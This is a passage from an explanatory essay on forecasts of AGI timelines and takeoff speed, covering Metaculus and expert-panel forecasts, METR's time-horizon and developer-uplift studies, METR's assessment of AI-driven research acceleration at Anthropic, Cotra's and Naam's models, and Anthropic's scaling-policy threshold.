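| AGI in 2030, very short takeoff | 2030 | 1 year | 2031 |
| Late AGI, short takeoff | 2040 | 2 years | 2042 |
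| **Median of the column** | **2030** | **2 years** | **2037** |

The forecaster's median date for AGI is 2030, and the median takeoff is two years, with a two-thirds chance that it will last two years or less. The three possible dates for superintelligence are 2031, 2037 and 2042, so the median is 2037, not the 2032 that comes from adding the median takeoff to the median AGI date. A reader who saw only the two median dates would subtract them and wrongly conclude that the forecaster expected a seven-year takeoff.

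The 38 months on Metaculus is the difference between two medians, while the 28 months is the median of a difference, so the two figures could differ even if the same people had answered every question consistently.

Different groups of people probably forecast the dates and the interval, though, since about 1,800 or 1,900 people had forecast each date and only 357 had forecast the interval. Some will have forgotten to update one answer after changing another, and some may have had different systems in mind when they read "weak AGI".

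Forecasters also have little to gain from fixing such problems. Metaculus scheduled the superintelligent AI question to resolve in 2200 and the oracle question in 2300. Both could resolve much sooner if superintelligence arrives, but someone who doubts that it will come this century can't expect to find out how accurate their forecasts were. People usually trust a crowd because its members learn from their mistakes, but forecasters have not yet been able to do that on these questions.

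### Recent panels and interviews

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

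Headlines that say experts expect AGI by 2050 omit the assumption behind that date. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give agreement by 2050 only a 40 percent chance (half of 80 percent). The experts' 75th percentile was 2065, so the chance would rise to 60 percent by then (three-quarters of 80 percent), passing 50 percent in the late 2050s.

These forecasts estimate when AGI will arrive, not how long takeoff will last. Strictly, they predict when a panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after a company first runs it internally. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to reword one of its earlier results because readers could mistake a forecast of the panel's opinion for a probability of the event.

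The panel's medians also don't show how much the experts disagreed. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best AI to reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours, at an 80 percent success rate, by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

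METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports forecasts about the speed of AI progress. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, or three times as fast. The experts' median probability was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent.

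A low answer could mean that a forecaster expects AI to automate research too late for the deadline, or expects automation not to speed up progress much. METR therefore also asked for forecasts assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' forecast then rose to 18 percent, which suggests that much of their doubt was about whether AI would be capable enough in time. The experts' forecast barely changed, at 20.5 percent. They may already have expected such AI, or thought it would still not be capable enough to cause the acceleration. But they thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

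Threefold progress is much slower than foom, because three years of progress would still take a year. It might also happen before AGI. The experts generally assumed that it would imply AGI, but the superforecasters were split, so participants answered the same question with different views of the two thresholds, even though the study was designed to isolate acceleration. METR calls the results suggestive. The 18 participants sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so one more person could have shifted a median noticeably.

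Interviews can reveal the reasons behind such numbers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what could hold it back and what the risks were.

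Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 doubted explosive growth because of technical constraints. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. The AI Futures Project's takeoff forecasts depend on a similar distinction between research taste and coding.

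Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said that, from their work inside the companies, they had seen sceptical predictions fail. They also acknowledged that believers are more likely to take jobs there, and others pointed out that companies have investors to impress. One interviewee said that anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion at a university risks looking like a crackpot. Each group's views therefore partly reflect where its members work, so a survey's average will depend on how many people it includes from each.

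The interviews are more relevant to takeoff than to the date of AGI, but they don't measure how long takeoff would last. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining, exponential improvement and set no time limit, so an interviewee could expect one that took ten years. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, some of whom they found through personal contacts, and they make no claim about what AI researchers in general believe.

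One of their findings also matters for interpreting the Metaculus forecasts. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep AI that could speed up AI research for their own use, and only four expected them to release it. Metaculus dates weak AGI by its public announcement. If a company used such a system privately for a year before announcing it, but announced its superintelligence as soon as it had it, the takeoff measured from public announcements would be a year shorter than the real one.

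## What trials and company data show about acceleration

Most forecasts of takeoff depend on a guess about how much AI speeds up AI research. Since 2025 researchers have tried to measure the speed-up directly, using trials, surveys and company records. People often cite the results alongside tests of what AI can do, such as whether a model can finish a day's programming. Those tests help to date AGI, but they don't show whether earlier models helped developers build the tested model sooner, which is what matters for foom.

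### The length of task AI can finish

METR measures what AI can do by the length of the tasks it can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR put this horizon at about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 14 and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled nearly eight times in three years, or about once every four and a half months.

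The recent trend may be steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 revision of the test, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

At an 80 percent success rate, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of only about an hour, far shorter than its horizon at 50 percent. The 50 percent figure makes AGI look closer than it is, because an employee who failed at half of their two-day tasks would soon lose the job. METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. Its result for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026, was "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

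Even a perfect record of time horizons would provide little evidence about foom. If a company triples its training budget and its models' horizons grow tenfold, the graph of horizons over time looks the same whether AI did half of the research or none of it. Anthropic has written that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that finding out requires evidence from inside the companies.

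### Trials and surveys of people who use AI

Randomised trials give the cleanest measure of a speed-up. In early 2025, METR ran one with open-source programmers, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. On average, tasks took about 20 percent longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had cut the time by about 20 percent. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with the tools.

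The tools soon improved, and METR (2026) announced new data on developers in its February progress report. Kwa explains that METR could not run a proper randomised trial because many programmers by then had too strong a preference for using AI.

This creates a selection bias that makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time on five of them and save nothing on the rest. If the programmer withholds the first five to avoid having to do them without AI, only the other five enter the trial, which then finds no benefit. Across all ten tasks, AI would save a quarter of the time. The same bias arises if the people who gain most from AI decline to take part. Their refusal is evidence that AI helps them, but it doesn't show by how much.

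METR turned to surveys instead. In one published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent said AI had tripled their speed but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

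Those answers suggest a steady rise, but the programmers in the 2025 trial also answered sincerely and got the direction of the effect wrong. METR (2026) made the same complaint about Anthropic in May, when it reviewed a report in which the company used a staff survey as evidence that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before full automation.

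### Anthropic's code and automation figures

Anthropic has published data that depend less on its staff's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa worked out what this implies for researchers, who do much more than write code. If half of a researcher's time used to go on coding, code output has risen by a factor M, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives a researcher's total output as:

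uplift = M^0.5 = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa found that the answer is nearly the same whether code and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, researchers can produce eight times as much code only because AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees their time for other work. If they are substitutes, researchers have moved most of their time into coding, so the gain per hour must be smaller.

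The bigger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten programmers who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If AI inflates Anthropic's line count by a mid-range factor of 1.83, and helps less with the code that matters most, the uplift falls to about 2. Researchers may also be writing programs that hardly matter, because doing so has become easy and fun. Kwa considered 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, but others at METR disagreed.

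Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate in March 2026, with a median response that AI had multiplied their output by four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI assistance if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

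In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research AI performs. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for outsiders to follow AI's role in building its successors. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy.

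By August, Claude was leading about 26 percent of the work, up from below 1 percent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

This is fast progress toward automated research, but the share of tasks AI leads doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, if people spend much of the saved time checking AI's work. Another weakness is that Claude graded Claude's contribution.

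OpenAI's figures also show how much its researchers used AI, but not what they got from it. According to Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the top 10% of its researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then measured the pace of progress itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work in detail. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took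 no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score had risen since October 2025 with how quickly it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
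|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

If the estimate of 1.9 is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. But the statistical interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was. Most, but not all, of the METR team agreed on a figure of about two.

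METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration comes from that error.

Before METR's assessment, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analysed the index scores that Anthropic released with Mythos Preview. The measured acceleration was 1.86 or 4.28 times, depending on where the analyst placed the bend in the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise at its old rate. Including the models that Anthropic kept for internal use makes that reading much harder to defend. METR dated each model by when most employees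 could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

A faster pace is relevant to foom only if AI caused it. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. But by October 2026, METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Another researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they could try far more ideas.

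The 80 percent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers had seen "signs of life". People were therefore still running the research in October, though with much better tools.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help competitors go faster. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and METR's account of possible bottlenecks. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on scores and interviews. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before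 METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was "hard to say exactly" how much AI was speeding up research. He admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR's conclusion is still the best evidence available, because its staff saw data that nobody else outside the company has seen and had no stake in a high figure. But the public evidence is also consistent with an acceleration of 1.4 times or less.

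### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

A company that doubles its pace of progress must have sped up its researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) estimated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, which came out the day after METR published its assessment. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Cotra began with effective compute, which is the product of training compute and software efficiency, so their growth rates add. If each used to supply half of the growth and training compute keeps growing as before, software must supply 1.5 times the old total to double the growth rate of effective compute. It must therefore improve three times as fast. If software used to supply two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimated a software speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, then widened the range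 to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need compute for experiments, and AI assistance does not create any. Cotra assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which gives:

pace of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute growing as it would have anyway, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Labour uplift must therefore be between 4 and 9.

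Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that has moved at double speed for months has used up the easy ideas sooner, so it needs more help than at the start to keep that pace. It can't get this help from hiring, which has continued at roughly the old rate. Cotra therefore raised the figure to about 10, which she called very uncertain. A figure of 10 is equivalent to every researcher living through ten days for each calendar day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

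The table repeats her first two steps for different values of the pace, including the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI.

| Overall pace due to AI | Uplift if software supplied two thirds of past growth | Uplift if it supplied half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 16 | 25 |

Within the range that would not have surprised METR, the uplift runs from about 2 to 25, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. It also depends on the square root, which assumes that experiment compute counts for half of research input. If it counted for two thirds, Cotra's 2 to 3 would have to be cubed instead of squared, giving 8 to 27.

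Kwa had earlier calculated, using a formula from Greenblatt, that an uplift of only about 3.5 would double the pace. The formula gives labour slightly more weight than Cotra does, but the results differ mainly because Kwa was doubling the output of research and development, whereas Cotra counted software as only one of two sources of capability growth.

Informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff in October offer a possible check on Cotra's estimate. On average, respondents said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which Cotra found surprisingly close to her own number. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. Given the results of the 2025 trial, the agreement between the two numbers should not count for much.

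The conclusion that drew the most attention is in the subtitle of Cotra's essay: "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". This conclusion depends on compounding, because a constant tenfold uplift would not be enough to keep the pace of progress even doubled as ideas got harder to find.

### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects progress to be incredibly rapid by the standards of other technologies. But he calculates that this feedback loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. Each further gain in AI has taken exponentially more resources, so he thinks better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. He also argues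 that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that AI use brings sharply diminishing returns, despite the impressive statistics about it.

A loop can speed up research without sustaining itself. As an illustration, suppose that every unit of AI progress leads, through better research tools, to a further k units. Those lead to k² units more, and so on. Total progress is then:

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

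A feedback loop of strength k makes progress 1/(1 − k) times as fast as it would be without the loop, and the loop sustains itself only when k reaches 1. If the loop would have to be ten times as strong to sustain itself, k is 0.1 and progress is only about 11 percent faster. If it would have to be five times as strong, k is 0.2 and progress is 25 percent faster. Making progress 1.7 times as fast requires a k of about 0.4, and doubling the pace requires 0.5.

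Naam's own model is more elaborate, and his measure of strength may not correspond exactly to k. His figures are still hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate, though they would fit the low end of its range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast. He also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR published six weeks later and had found some at one company. Naam allowed for this kind of surprise, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the field needs better data.

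But his main point still holds. With k at 0.5, progress goes twice as fast and stays at that pace. At 0.9, it would go ten times as fast. An explosion would require k to keep rising as AI takes over more of the research, and to rise faster than ideas get harder to find. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This suggests k could rise, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's view.

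Before the assessment came out, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* showed that AI companies' combined revenue can grow faster even when no single company's growth speeds up. The revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so much of the change came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. METR's figure of 1.9 avoids this problem because it compares one company with its own past, but for the same reason it can't show that AI development as a whole has doubled its pace.

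Another doubt is that METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal and grade the answer, and is weaker evidence about research taste. An AI with poor taste could run ten experiments in an afternoon and find nothing useful. Patel replies that AI research is unusually well suited to what AI already does well. Companies mostly want methods that measurably make training cheaper or models smarter, and they don't need a theory of why those methods work. Patel quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions in mathematics, where understanding is the purpose. But AI has solved famous problems through persistence without that ability, and Patel expects the same approach to work on training methods.

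Patel's reply makes an early acceleration more plausible but does not by itself bring AGI closer. Linch (2026) observes in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the models that sped up Anthropic's research can't yet run a successful medium-sized internet business. If AI research is closer to mathematics than to running a business, that supports Tadepalli's doubt that automated research would lead quickly to AGI.

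The acceleration surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, although Anthropic had already estimated in September that the factor was at least 1.5. Mowshowitz wrote that when progress is exponential, small differences in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when things happen.

### Anthropic's threshold

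Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for acceleration. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

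Neither condition requires AGI. A company could cross this threshold with an AI that is very bad at law or management. It could also reach AGI without crossing the threshold if AGI were too expensive to run widely.

In the autumn, people disputed whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold. The company's public risk report in August estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that exceeding 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

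METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Cotra went further the next day, writing that the company appeared to have crossed it.

Anthropic's position on the threshold changed within days. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press), so it had to describe its risks to investors. In its early November prospectus, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two later documents. On 9 November, in a safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said with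 some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. In an amended prospectus filed the next day, it said that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

Both statements can be true, because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. Anthropic has therefore declared that AI is doubling its pace, or soon will, without claiming that any existing model has done so. The July version was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

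### A doubled pace and years compressed into months

At double the old pace, a year of progress takes six months. An intelligence explosion might fit five years of progress into six months, which requires ten times the old pace. Going from double to ten times the old pace takes more than two further doublings.

The table shows how much the time to superintelligence depends on whether those doublings happen. It starts from a doubled pace and assumes that superintelligence would take either five or ten years to reach at the old pace, though nobody knows the real figure.

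| What happens to the pace | Time to cover five years of old progress | Time to cover ten years |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at double | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| It doubles again every year | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| It doubles again every six months | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |
| It doubles again every three months | 9 months | Just under a year |

If superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace of progress, it can arrive within a year only if the pace doubles about every three months. Cotra's extrapolation is therefore a claim about how quickly the acceleration will grow. METR measured only one change in pace, between two long periods, which isn't enough to tell whether the pace rose once and will stay there or will keep rising.

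These times are also measured from now, whereas takeoff is measured from AGI. A faster pace today shortens the wait for AGI whatever happens later. If AGI was six years away at the old pace, progress that stayed twice as fast would bring it in three. The same speedup would shorten a six-year takeoff to three years, which is still far from foom.

Another assessment in late 2027 could distinguish some of these cases. If the pace were still about twice the old one, Naam's view that the loop can't sustain itself would look much stronger. If it were eight times the old pace or more, an explosion would be hard to deny, even with error bars as wide as METR's. A result of 2.5 times would tell us very little, because choices in the analysis alone moved the 2026 estimate by more than the difference between 2 and 2.5.
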